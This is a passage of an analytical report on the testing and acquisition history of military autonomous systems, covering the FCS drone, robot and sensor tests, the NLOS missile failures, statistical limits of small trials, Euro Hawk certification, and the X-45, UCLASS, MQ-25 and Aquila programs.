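
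### The first user test

In August and September 2009, an infantry company and a scout platoon used the equipment at Fort Bliss, Texas. They carried out 14 missions, by day and night, in four 96-hour scenarios. Their opponents were mechanized troops and paramilitaries, with civilians on the battlefield. David Duma, the deputy head of the operational test office (DOT&E), described the results to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in April 2010.

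The main measure of reliability was the mean time between system aborts, which is the hours of use divided by the number of failures that made the system unusable. The Army repeated the user test in September 2010, after a developmental test that July:

| Hours between system aborts | Required | User test, 2009 | Developmental test, July 2010 | User test, September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack drone | 23 | 1.5 | 107 | 3.1 |
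| Small robot | 42 | 5.2 | 339 | 178 |
| Ground sensor for open terrain | 127 | 52 | 595 | 308 |
| Ground sensor for buildings | 105 | 25 | 503 | 157 |
| Network kit | 112 | 33 | 79 | 79 |

All five fell far short in 2009. GAO reported a higher figure for the drone, about 5 hours, but that was still less than a quarter of the requirement.

Some of the most serious problems occurred without any breakdown. The Army wanted a soldier to steer the small robot from up to 1,000 meters away. In the test, the radio link typically reached 125 to 150 meters in the open and 50 to 75 meters around buildings. The robot was supposed to keep soldiers out of danger, but operators had to get so close to the places they were inspecting that the evaluators counted several of them as killed.

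Because the drones were unreliable, the unit pooled them at battalion level to have spares, although the Army had designed them for platoons and companies. They lacked the range to cover a battalion's larger area, and DOT&E could not judge how well they would have served a platoon. About half the pictures from the open-terrain sensors were blank or blurry, and the sensors gave the unit no intelligence it could act on.

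The test was unfair to the equipment because five of the six systems used pre-production radios and the Army had already planned many design changes. It was also lenient, since nobody tried to jam the radios or attack the network. DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* concluded that none of the systems was ready for combat. The Army's own test command was milder, finding that the systems it could assess were effective with limitations, but too unreliable to be suitable for use.

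Boeing's *Early-Infantry Brigade Combat Team Capabilities Complete Key Test* (2009) announced only that the equipment had "completed" the test, not that it had passed. That was accurate, since the official assessment was still to come.

### Production before the second test

On December 24, 2009, the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved production of the equipment, except the missile system, for one brigade. In the approval memorandum, the chief acknowledged that the network was immature, that there were large reliability shortfalls, and that the network's value to troops was unclear, but justified going ahead by the need to support the soldiers then at war.

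GAO objected that the Army had not designated any of the systems as urgent. Pentagon policy also required a test of production-standard equipment before such a decision, and the 2009 test had used substitutes. GAO had the stronger case, since the memorandum listed follow-up actions but did not specify which faults the Army had to fix before it could buy more. Soldiers at war needed equipment quickly, but a drone that failed every hour and a half was unlikely to help them.

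The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to correct the faults before buying more sets. It also required the Army to repeat the user test because of the poor results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2011).

### The second user test

The Army repeated the test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, using a battalion with two equipped companies and running three 96-hour scenarios. The manufacturers had spent much of the year fixing faults. After the 2009 test, the Army's test command had calculated that none of the five systems in the table could meet its reliability requirement by the final operational test without extensive redesign. Three of the five met it in September 2010, so the repairs worked better than forecast.

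The drone is the clearest example of why a developmental test cannot replace a user test. In the developmental test in July, it averaged 107 hours between aborts, more than four times the required 23. Two months later, with soldiers operating it, it averaged 3.1. DOT&E counted 19 aborts, which implies only about 59 hours of use. Even with that small sample, the 95 percent interval is roughly 2 to 5 hours, well below the requirement.

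Four of the 19 aborts were crashes that DOT&E linked to fueling. The drone had no fuel gauge or window to check the level. A soldier had to estimate the fuel in the tank and type the number into the controller, which then calculated what remained during the flight. If the estimate was too high, the drone could run out of fuel in flight. An engineer who fuels the same aircraft every day may never make that mistake, so a developmental test can easily miss it.

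The drone also had drawbacks unrelated to reliability. It came in two packs of up to 56 pounds each, and nobody in the test carried it on their back. People could hear it from 2 kilometers away and see it from 4 kilometers, its maximum range.

The ground sensors had the opposite problem. Both types exceeded their reliability requirements, and a sensor could run for 308 hours without failing. But they were heavy, hard to hide and slow to set up, and their pictures were often too dark or blurry to use. DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)* found that they provided little useful intelligence.

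The results for the network kit were the most damaging to the idea behind FCS. DOT&E reported that the sensors, drones and robots collected about 4,000 images, but the kits forwarded only five of them to higher headquarters. This was partly because pictures from a platoon's sensors were of little use above company level, so soldiers mostly used the equipment without connecting it to the network. Starting a kit took between 25 minutes and 10 hours. Unit leaders went back to their old radios because the new one was unreliable for voice commands.

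The small robot, the most successful piece of FCS, was the only one that did well enough for DOT&E to recommend sending it to units. It was useful mainly as a separate machine steered by a soldier. Soldiers used it successfully on various missions, though its radio range still needed work. According to DOT&E, they set up the gateway that linked it to the network on only 4 of 35 taskings, and sent one image through the gateway in the whole test.

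On February 3, 2011, acquisition chief Ashton Carter ended the drone and the ground sensors. Army officials called this the "conclusion" of the whole infantry package, Inside Defense reported. But Carter let the Army equip two brigades with 81 network kits each and three brigades with 38 robots each, according to Defense One's *Army sheds more remnants of FCS program* (2011). The test results supported buying the robots but not the network kits, which DOT&E had found did nothing to help units accomplish their missions. The Pentagon defended the kits as a foundation for the Army's future network. That might justify buying some for experiments, but it is a weaker reason to equip a second brigade.

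### The missile that missed

The Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System, the program's boxed missiles, had its own computer and radio and could reach targets up to 40 kilometers away. DOT&E described four ways for the missile to find its target:

- it could follow a laser that a soldier pointed at the target;
- it could start with the laser, then use its infrared seeker to choose the exact point to hit;
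- it could fly to a set of coordinates;
- it could search for a target by itself, using the seeker and recognition software.

The missile had reliability problems before soldiers ever fired it. By September 2009 it had succeeded in 8 of 13 flights, or 62 percent, against a requirement of 85 percent. DOT&E warned that the program's schedule left little time to fix any new faults. In that month's user test at Fort Bliss, the launcher ran 259 hours between aborts against a requirement of 125, but the soldiers only simulated firing.

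They fired real missiles at White Sands between January 26 and February 5, 2010, Inside Defense reported. Forward observers picked out actual tanks, armored vehicles and a truck, and the armored targets carried realistic countermeasures. Duma's testimony confirms press reports that two of the six missiles hit and four missed. The four that missed were aimed at a moving tank 20 kilometers away, a moving infantry vehicle at 10, a parked tank at 30 and a parked truck at 35, according to *NLOS Missile Not Very Precise* (2010), citing Defense News. The missile aimed at the infantry vehicle landed 20 meters off, and the one aimed at the truck landed 25 kilometers off.

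By April the Army had found the cause of one miss and likely causes of two others. The known cause was a typical integration fault. The launcher misread temperature data from the artillery computer, then disarmed the warhead and made the missile ignore the laser. The other two misses apparently came from a motor problem and a failed circuit board.

The launcher also did much worse than at Fort Bliss, where it had passed comfortably five months earlier. It aborted about every 12 hours, and the navigation system caused six of the seven aborts. The launcher was running a new version of its navigation software for the first time, and the update had made it less reliable.

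The Army asked Congress for patience and more tests, according to *Details Emerge On Army's Failed NLOS-LS Missile* (2010). A month later, it recommended cancellation, and the Pentagon agreed. DOT&E noted that the formal reason was that the system was not cost-effective, so the misses were only part of the case against it. The Army could probably have fixed a misread temperature or a bad circuit board, but it would still have had to decide whether the missile was worth the price.

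### How much a small test can prove

Two hits in six is a success rate of 33 percent, but six firings are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 percent to about 78 percent, so either a very poor missile or a fairly good one could have produced this result.

The Arizona Daily Star reported that the missile had succeeded in 12 of 17 earlier flights. If its true success rate was 71 percent, as those flights suggest, it would still succeed in two or fewer of six flights about 7 percent of the time. The scores alone are only modest evidence that the missile did worse in soldiers' hands. The misread temperature is better evidence because it arose from connecting the launcher to the Army's real artillery computer.

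The test was still large enough to answer the Army's most important question, which was whether the missile met the 85 percent requirement. A missile that met it would hit two or fewer times in six only about 0.6 percent of the time. Across all the flights, the missile succeeded 14 times in 23, or 61 percent, the same reliability figure that Duma gave. The interval for that result is about 39 to 80 percent, which is also below the requirement.

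The infrared seeker mattered most for autonomy because the missile needed it to search for targets by itself. Missiles using the seeker hit 5 of 11 targets, while laser-guided ones hit 5 of 7. These results don't establish that the laser worked better, because if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the laser's favor would occur by chance about 28 percent of the time.

A small test can reveal that a weapon fails often. It cannot establish that a weapon fails rarely. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

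(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
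|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The Army planned 18 developmental flights of the missile and six user firings. Even if all 24 had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 12 percent. That rate might be acceptable if a failed missile sometimes landed in an empty field, but it would be far too high if each failure meant that a weapon that picks its own targets attacked a bus or a friendly vehicle. To show that such errors happen in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without an error.

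Nobody will fire 3,000 expensive missiles in a test. Testers can collect thousands of trials cheaply by flying the seeker on an aircraft without firing anything, or by feeding recorded scenes to the software. But these trials have to be independent. A thousand pictures of one tank on one afternoon contain much less information than pictures of a thousand tanks in different places and weather. And if a simulation is faulty, software that makes no errors in it may still make frequent errors in the field.

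### Euro Hawk and the evidence of safety

Safety regulators face the same problem, and Germany canceled a drone program because of it. Euro Hawk was a version of the American Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone that flies planned routes on its own while operators monitor it. Germany wanted five to intercept radio and radar signals. The first arrived in July 2011 and was making development flights from an air base near Munich when the defense ministry gave up the other four in May 2013. By then Germany had spent €508 million of a planned €1.2 billion, according to German press reports cited in AIN's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013).

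Defense Minister Thomas de Maizière told parliament it was "better an end with horror than a horror without end," according to AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013), which described the cancellation as a way to cut costs. DW's *De Maiziere under fire* (2013) attributed it to certification problems and sharply rising costs. These explanations are compatible because certifying the aircraft was part of what had become so expensive.

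A prototype can fly on a provisional permit, but a fleet in regular service needs type certification, a regulator's finding that the design is safe. More prototype flights could not supply enough evidence for that. Suppose a regulator allows one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from flights alone would take about 300,000 hours without a crash, or 300 years for one aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year. Regulators therefore rely heavily on records of how engineers designed the aircraft, wrote its software and tested its parts.

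Germany did not have all those records in a usable form. The German government confirmed in the Bundestag's *Weitere Verwendung der HALE-Drohne Euro Hawk* (2014) that its lawyers had examined whether the American papers were good enough and complete enough for German certification. Bundestag members who later questioned the government wrote that the US government had classified some of the documents. Spatz, a member of a governing party, wrote in *Euro Hawk* that the American partners either could not produce the necessary evidence or were not allowed to release it. Spatz also blamed the original plan, which accepted that Germany might end up with one working aircraft and no certified fleet. Spatz had a political interest in blaming early decisions, but the missing evidence also appears in the other accounts.

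German officials had some warning. In June 2013, Bettina Hagedorn of the opposition asked the government a question in the Bundestag that assumed it was known by late 2011 that regular certification would cost much more. Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures* reports that Angelika Bauch, an auditor, told the parliamentary inquiry that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the program in 2011.

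The government's lawyers advised against suing for damages. Germany would have had to prove its case, and the contractor was a joint company with limited assets whose owners were not liable. Afterward the government began to move military aircraft certification into a single office. That should reduce delays in the German bureaucracy, but it cannot provide evidence that a foreign manufacturer never recorded or may not share.

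The Euro Hawk case shows that a buyer can own a working machine and still be unable to establish that it is safe, though it does not show that the aircraft was dangerous. The same could happen to a buyer of targeting software whose contract does not secure access to the training data and test records.

### What learned software adds

Testing is harder when software learns its behavior from examples, because the rule of three applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose a target recognizer makes no mistakes in 3,000 varied scenes, which would suggest an error rate of no more than one in 1,000. None of the scenes includes vehicles under a particular kind of netting. If scenes with that netting make up 1 percent of those in a war, and the recognizer gets half of them wrong, its overall error rate is at least 0.5 percent, five times the limit suggested by the test.

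An enemy who discovers the netting problem will use more netting. If netting appears in a fifth of all scenes, the error rate rises to 10 percent, although the software has not changed. Random sampling is a poor guide to performance against such an enemy. Testers also need a team that searches for ways to fool the system, and a failure that this team can reproduce at will matters even if it would rarely happen by accident. The 2009 test at Fort Bliss, which included no jamming, would have been a bad model for testing such software.

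Updates multiply the number of trials needed. A developer who issues a new version every month, and has to show an error rate below one in 1,000 each time, needs about 36,000 trials a year without an error. Testers can reduce the work by running each version automatically on a stored set of scenes. But developers who keep seeing the same scenes will tune the software to them, perhaps without meaning to, so testers have to keep some scenes secret and collect new ones, especially after the enemy changes tactics.

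It may be reasonable to demand less evidence for a small change than for a new model. With the missile launcher's navigation software, engineers could at least look for the altered lines of code and ask which functions they affected. But retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, and engineers have no comparable way to confine the effects to one function.

### Outdated test policy

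The Pentagon's testing rules lag behind the practices of leading companies, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025). When those companies develop complex products, they involve testers from the beginning, test in short, repeated cycles, seek user feedback throughout, and share detailed digital models of the product. GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for major programs and the middle tier of acquisition, which together account for most weapons spending.

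GAO reviewed the plans of selected current programs and found no evidence that they had used these methods. Air Force test officials told GAO that, in the past, testers had often withheld their findings from a program until the final report was signed, so engineers learned about faults late.

GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The gap was more basic for artificial intelligence, where DOT&E's own 2023 plan called for updated guidance on testing systems that use it.

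GAO also questioned the common complaint that testing slows programs down. Programs often blame delays on faults found in tests, but GAO compared testing to a canary in a coal mine because it warns of trouble that usually began with unrealistic plans. The user tests of the FCS equipment fit this description, since they did not cause the drone's crashes and the Army might have sent the drone to war without them.

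In November 2025, six months after ordering staff cuts at DOT&E, the Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum telling the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The memorandum also called for modern test facilities and more adaptable testing, which GAO also wants. GAO had already finished its analysis and did not assess the changes.

Better digital models would help with some of FCS's problems. The Army's test command already models its vehicle ranges, so it can vary the weather and run many more trials than it could outdoors. But a model of the backpack drone would probably have missed the fueling errors unless someone had thought to include a soldier guessing the fuel level. Handing an early version to soldiers is a more dependable way to find such faults.

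### Testing in use

Armies at war cannot always wait for a full test, and they can learn things from using equipment that they would not learn on a test range. DOT&E itself has praised programs, including the MRAP armored trucks and the Reaper drone, that combined operational testing with the training of the first unit to receive the equipment. This saved weeks or months and gave troops proven tactics along with the equipment.

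The small FCS robot supports part of this argument. After soldiers had a bad experience with it in 2009, the manufacturer changed the software, circuit boards, camera and flippers. A year later, it ran 34 times as long between aborts. Early contact with users helped produce the one item that testers recommended. But this happened on a test range, where operators' deaths were only simulated.

Using unfinished equipment in combat is easiest to defend when it replaces something worse, as the MRAP did in Iraq. The case is also stronger if users can notice a failure immediately, as when a robot stops, and carry on without the equipment. Someone also has to record the failures and have the authority to withdraw the equipment, or the troops will bear the risk of a test without anyone learning from it.

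A weapon that chooses its own targets meets these conditions poorly. If it hits the wrong vehicle 30 kilometers away, the crew that launched it may never find out. Civilians are among the people most likely to suffer from the mistake, and they have no say in the trial. Because commanders send weapons where they expect them to work, a good combat record may not predict how well the weapons will work in harder settings.

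An army could collect evidence more safely by letting the software choose targets without letting it fire. Soldiers would make every decision, while the software recorded what it would have attacked. This could yield thousands of trials in real weather against a real enemy. Analysts would still have to establish what each target was, because the soldiers would sometimes be wrong too.

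## When the aircraft flew but no service wanted it

Some autonomy programs failed even though their technology worked. In 2013 the Navy launched an uncrewed jet, the X-47B, from an aircraft carrier and landed it back on deck, but it never bought a fleet of them. Thirteen years later, the Navy still has no uncrewed aircraft in regular service on its carriers. The one it is now buying will mainly refuel crewed fighters.

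### A small aircraft that had to grow

In the late 1990s, DARPA and the Air Force began work on an uncrewed aircraft to attack radars and antiaircraft missiles, one of the most dangerous jobs for a pilot. In 1999 they chose Boeing to build two demonstrators, called the X-45A. The operational aircraft would take off, fly and land by itself, while people stayed involved in choosing targets and releasing weapons. Program officials wanted it to cost a third as much to buy as the Joint Strike Fighter and at least 75 percent less to operate. Much of the operating saving depended on being able to store the aircraft in a crate, with its wings off, for up to ten years until a war began.

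Congress set a goal in 2000 of making a third of the military's deep-strike force uncrewed by 2010. The program then had to do more in less time, GAO reported in 2003. The Pentagon moved the first deliveries up from 2011 to 2007, and in 2002 the Air Force added radar jamming and a longer range to the requirements. The longer range required fuel tanks inside the wings, so the wings could no longer be removed for storage as planned.

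| | X-45A | X-45B | X-45C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 12,000 lb | About 21,000 lb | 35,000 lb |
| Payload | 1,500 lb | 2,000 lb | 4,500 lb |
| Combat radius, in nautical miles | 450 | 850 | 1,100 to 1,300 |
| Role | Demonstrator | Planned Air Force prototype | Planned joint prototype |

While preparing its 2004 budget, the Air Force removed all the program's money except what it needed to finish two prototypes already under contract. It considered the X-45B too small for the role it wanted most. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) reports that the Air Force wanted to end the program, but a Pentagon task force with only advisory power persuaded it to continue. The same task force persuaded the Navy not to end Fire Scout, the helicopter drone that FCS also planned to use.

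The technology was also far from finished. By February 2003 the X-45A had completed 55 of 160 planned demonstrations, mostly of basic flight. It had not begun the hardest ones, in which several aircraft would work together or hunt mobile targets, so its flights were weak evidence that it could fight. The program rated five of the 15 technologies and other attributes it tracked as high risk, meaning they had less than a 30 percent chance of working as intended in the first operational aircraft. Autonomous operation and targeting were two of the five.

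### One program for two services

The Navy had started its own project with DARPA in 1999, for an aircraft that would scout ahead of crewed attack planes. Northrop Grumman built a demonstrator, the X-47A, which first flew in February 2003. By then the Secretary of Defense's office had ordered the two services to merge their efforts. The result was the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program (J-UCAS), in which Boeing's X-45C would compete with Northrop Grumman's larger X-47B.

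GAO thought one program would be more efficient than two, but warned that services had often declined to pay for joint technology because it did not directly serve their own missions. The Navy and the Air Force also wanted different aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy emphasized surveillance more, while the Air Force wanted to attack air defenses and jam radars.

Support soon weakened. Congress cut the Air Force's J-UCAS money for 2005 by almost half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward an Unmanned Bomber* reported that in December 2004 the Pentagon moved the program from DARPA to the Air Force and cut $1.1 billion from its planned funding through 2011. A joint Air Force and Navy office took over in November 2005 and planned a fly-off between the two designs.

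The Pentagon's defense review of February 2006 ended J-UCAS before the fly-off. Under the review, the Air Force was to start developing a new bomber and the Navy was to develop a longer-range uncrewed carrier aircraft. A Navy rear admiral said of joint programs that "we never carry it across the goal line," according to *Who Killed the Killer Drone* (2006).

J-UCAS ended mainly because the Pentagon gave each service a separate aircraft to pursue, not because it had lost interest in uncrewed strike aircraft. The same review expected about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force to be uncrewed, according to a briefing by Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official responsible for such aircraft (Weatherington (2006), in *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*). The Pentagon moved $1.83 billion planned for 2007 through 2011 to a Navy budget line, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E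 Budget Item Justification* (2006).

### Carrier landings and the argument over strike

The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the X-47B demonstration to find out whether an uncrewed combat aircraft could operate from a carrier, and it succeeded in 2013. *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (Gertler, 2015) points out that the demonstration had no operational requirements of its own. Those belonged to a planned successor, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike aircraft (UCLASS).

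Gertler's history traces how the missions changed:

| Year | Program | Missions | Airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The Navy's first project | Surveillance | Protected |
| 2003 | J-UCAS | Surveillance, strike, jamming, attacks on air defenses | Deep in enemy territory |
| 2006 | The Navy's follow-on | Surveillance, strike, attacks on air defenses | High threat |
| 2011 | UCLASS | Surveillance, precision strike | Highly contested |
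| 2012 | UCLASS, revised | Surveillance, counterterrorism, light strike | Mostly uncontested |

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a board of senior officers from all the services, approved the 2011 version of the requirement, which described an aircraft that could survive in dangerous airspace, watch for long periods and strike precisely. In December 2012 the council rewrote it to favor surveillance in lightly defended airspace.

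Weatherington attributed the reduced strike role to "fiscal realities." The council made affordability its first priority and allowed at most $150 million for the aircraft needed to keep one patrol going 600 nautical miles away. It decided this before the X-47B had landed on a carrier, so the landings could not have influenced the decision.

The argument continued for three years. In January 2014 Navy Secretary Ray Mabus still described the goal as an autonomous aircraft that could strike in contested airspace. Three months later, the Navy's draft request to industry called for round-the-clock surveillance in uncontested airspace, with a light strike capability and room to add more later. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the requirements that year. The expected contract slipped by about three years, partly because the requirements changed. The Navy halted UCLASS in January 2016 and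 turned it into a tanker program, the MQ-25, according to GAO (2017).

### The tanker

A tanker was easier for the Navy to accept because it solved a problem for the fighter squadrons. F/A-18 Super Hornets had been refueling other Super Hornets, which wore out expensive fighters and kept them from combat missions. The MQ-25 is meant to take over that job by delivering at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. Surveillance is its secondary mission, according to the Department of Defense (2022).

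CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, accused naval aviation leaders of favoring a 12-hour surveillance flight over fuel load in the tanker's design, although their superiors had told them to extend the fighters' strike range. The 12-hour requirement had come from UCLASS.

In 2018 the Navy chose Boeing to build the MQ-25. A company-owned demonstrator flew in 2019 and refueled another aircraft in 2021, but the first of the Navy's developmental aircraft did not fly until April 2026, five years later than first planned. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) puts the program at $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or about $256 million each including development. The Pentagon now expects the aircraft to be ready for service in 2029, four years late, and attributes the delay to production problems, schedule changes and a labor strike.

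The Navy approved production in May 2026, a month after that first flight, and plans to keep testing until the end of fiscal 2029. The Pentagon's inspector general had warned in 2023 about starting production before finishing the tests, and GAO repeated the warning in 2026. In September the Navy awarded Boeing $562 million for the first production lot (Giangreco 2026, *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract*). Deliveries from that lot should begin in 2029, according to Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*.

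Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) reported that in October a carrier at sea controlled an MQ-25 more than 2,100 miles away. By November the aircraft had still not been aboard a carrier. The MQ-25 has a clear job and a service willing to pay for it, but it is late and expensive.

### Aquila, which had too many jobs

Aquila was a small, propeller-driven Army drone that soldiers flew from a ground station. It entered full development in 1979 with the simple purpose of showing commanders what lay beyond the next hill. Four soldiers were supposed to be able to carry it.

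The Army also wanted Aquila to fly by autopilot, find targets by day and night, correct artillery fire, guide shells with a laser and survive Soviet air defenses. These demands conflicted with the small airframe and with each other. Aquila needed a jam-resistant radio link to survive, but the link degraded the video, which made targets harder to find. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), GAO testimony to two House subcommittees, uses Aquila as an example of "requirements creep."

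| | 1978 estimate | 1987 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $123 million | $868 million |
| Procurement | $440 million | $1,157 million |
| Aircraft to buy | 780 | 376 |
| Total cost per aircraft | $0.7 million | $5.4 million |

The figures include ground equipment and inflation, so the aircraft itself did not become seven times as expensive. Part of the increase comes from spreading a larger development cost over half as many aircraft.

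In early 1987, soldiers at Fort Hood flew Aquila 105 times in an operational test. It met all its mission requirements on seven flights, or 7 percent. The standard was modest, because the Army's criteria for the separate steps of a mission implied an overall success rate of no more than 24 percent.

GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reports that once launched, Aquila completed its flight operations 84 percent of the time, better than the required 70 percent. But only 36 of the 105 launches (34 percent) took place within an hour of the order, and the requirement was 80 percent. Test officials compared the search for targets to looking through a soda straw, and operators found 12 percent of the stationary groups of armored vehicles, short of the required 30 percent.

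The Defense Department called GAO's criticism unduly harsh and blamed most of the problems on the troops' inexperience with the system. GAO agreed that training would help but considered the system's faults more serious. Its case was stronger for the launches, because hardware and software problems had delayed them. It was weaker for the searches, because test officials thought better technique would have found more targets. The Army abandoned Aquila later that year, after spending over $1 billion.

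The Navy's Pioneer drone had serious faults too. The Navy wanted drones like Israel's to direct its battleships' guns. Starting in 1986, it bought nine Pioneer systems for an estimated $87.7 million, skipping the usual development phase. Interference from ships' electronics and difficult recoveries at sea caused many crashes, and the Navy spent another $50 million to bring the system up to a minimum standard. Pioneer never met its full requirements, but the Navy and Marines used it in the 1991 Gulf War, Somalia and Bosnia. By 1997, it was the only one of eight American drone programs begun since 1979 to have reached operational service.

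Pioneer also had an easier job than Aquila, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a committed user. It does show that a service may repair a flawed aircraft that it has an immediate use for.

### Who owns a new capability

A service that adopts a new aircraft must pay for operators, mechanics, spare parts and training for decades. It needs doctrine, the agreed account of how its forces fight, so that commanders know when to ask for the aircraft. It also needs officers whose careers depend on the aircraft, because they will defend it when budgets shrink. The X-47B had a demonstration team whose work ended with the demonstration, whereas Super Hornets have squadrons, training schools and admirals who once flew fighters.

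A validated requirement is meant to record a service's commitment. Without one, even useful technology has no assured place in the long-term budget, as was the case with the Army's navigation kit for ground robots. In 2003 the X-45 had only program objectives, which the Air Force could change without reopening a formal requirement.

UCLASS had an approved requirement but lost most of its strike mission within 18 months. Such a requirement helps only if a service is willing to defend and fund it. The 2000 law setting a goal for uncrewed strike aircraft had the same weakness, since it did not make any service responsible for operating a particular aircraft. None of the X-45 or X-47 designs entered service.

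The Navy's problem persists and extends beyond aircraft. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified March 2025 report, found that the Navy still organizes requirements, money and purchasing around ships, submarines and aircraft. Autonomous systems have to compete with those large programs for funds, and little is left for them. The auditors, who interviewed more than 200 officials, also blamed frequent changes of leadership.

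Under this arrangement, a new technology can go unfunded even if nobody opposes it. Suppose navigation software would cost $60 million to develop and be worth $100 million to the Navy, spread evenly over five kinds of vessel. The managers of each kind of vessel would see only a $20 million benefit and decline to pay for it, although someone responsible for all five would buy it. GAO recommended that the Navy manage its autonomous systems as a single portfolio for this kind of reason.

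The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendations and later in 2025 put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems. In June 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations to the Navy as open, pending confirmation of what the Navy had done. Having a single executive in charge of buying may solve the problem of shared software, but the fleet still has to want the systems and provide crews to operate them.

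### Self-interest or justified doubt

One explanation is that the services protected their crewed aircraft. The X-45 was meant to do some of a fighter's work for much less money, and it competed for funding with the F-22 and the Joint Strike Fighter, both far larger programs. The MQ-25 helps crewed fighters without threatening to replace them.

The services may also have been right to doubt that these aircraft would survive, do useful work or stay affordable. From outside, the decisions look much the same under either explanation, and the evidence needed to tell the two explanations apart differs from case to case.

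The most useful evidence on the X-45 would be the analysis behind the Air Force's attempt to cut its funding. If planners had calculated that the X-45B could not reach the important targets, their objection was probably sincere, but self-interest becomes more likely if they accepted crewed aircraft with the same limits. The public record is mixed. Boeing's larger X-45C design resolved the complaint about size, yet the Pentagon ended the program before that version flew. But the high-risk ratings for targeting and autonomy gave the Air Force good reason for caution.

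For UCLASS, the question is whether the council had credible estimates that a strike version would cost too much, and whether it applied similar price limits to crewed aircraft. Critics argued that better air defenses and a Chinese antiship missile would keep carriers farther from their targets, making a long-range uncrewed aircraft more valuable. According to Aerospace America, the Navy answered that a tanker was the right budget choice given the state of the technology. Budget pressure is the best-documented cause. The MQ-25's delays also partly support the Navy's caution, since a strike aircraft that could survive in defended airspace would probably have been harder to build.

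Self-interest explains little of Aquila's failure. The Army once cut a full year of the drone's funding, but it also kept assigning it more tasks. A trial of a simpler Aquila, with an ordinary video link and no laser, could have shown whether the extra requirements caused the failure. Those requirements were probably not the whole cause, because operators detected only 22 percent of stationary vehicles that had no camouflage.

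The MQ-25 will provide a better test of the Navy's motives. If it operates reliably from carriers and the Navy still keeps uncrewed aircraft out of combat roles, technical doubt will be a less convincing reason for that choice. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that Boeing and the Navy are already considering wider roles for the aircraft. A validated requirement for one of those roles, funded in the Navy's budget, would be much stronger evidence of commitment than these discussions.

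## Which kinds of autonomy reached the field, and what has changed since

The cancelled programs all relied on autonomy, but that does not prove that autonomy caused them to fail, because the Pentagon also cancels many weapons that have crews and ordinary controls. The failure rate of ordinary programs and the autonomous systems that armies and navies did adopt help show how much autonomy mattered.

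### How often ordinary programs fail

In 2010 the Secretary of the Army asked a panel led by Gilbert Decker and Louis Wagner to find out why Army programs kept collapsing. The panel's report, *Army Strong* (2011), counts 22 major programs that the Army terminated between 1990 and 2010, including five that were parts of FCS.

The panel's cost table lists 13 of the others, including the Comanche helicopter, the Crusader howitzer, a bridge-laying vehicle and several missiles. Only two of the 13, the SADARM and BAT munitions, depended mainly on autonomy, since each was meant to find armored vehicles by itself after release.

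The panel also traced 40 major Army programs from the start of full development to first production. The Army cancelled 23 percent of them, and 68 percent ran late, by an average of 2.1 years. At least one was still in development, so the final cancellation rate could be higher. Major Army programs therefore had a substantial chance of failure even without any autonomy.

No comparable rate exists for autonomy programs. The nearest figure is GAO's 1997 count of eight American drone programs, of which only Pioneer had entered service. That record is much worse, but the sample is small, some of the programs were still under way, and a drone flown by radio may have little autonomy.

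The panel's yearly figures, in 2010 dollars, show how much development money went to programs that the Army later cancelled:

| Years | Army development spending | Spent on cancelled programs | Share | Share without FCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2002 | $38.2 billion | $9.4 billion | 25% | 25% |
| 2003 to 2009 | $59.9 billion | $22.9 billion | 38% | 6% |
| Whole period | $98.0 billion | $32.3 billion | 33% | 13% |

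The panel concluded that the Army lost about 25 percent a year even without FCS. Its figures support that only up to 2002. After that, FCS accounted for $19 billion, most of the loss. (RAND's lower total for FCS, about $14 billion, is not in 2010 dollars.) The figure for other programs after 2002 is low partly because the Army had had less time to cancel the newer ones.

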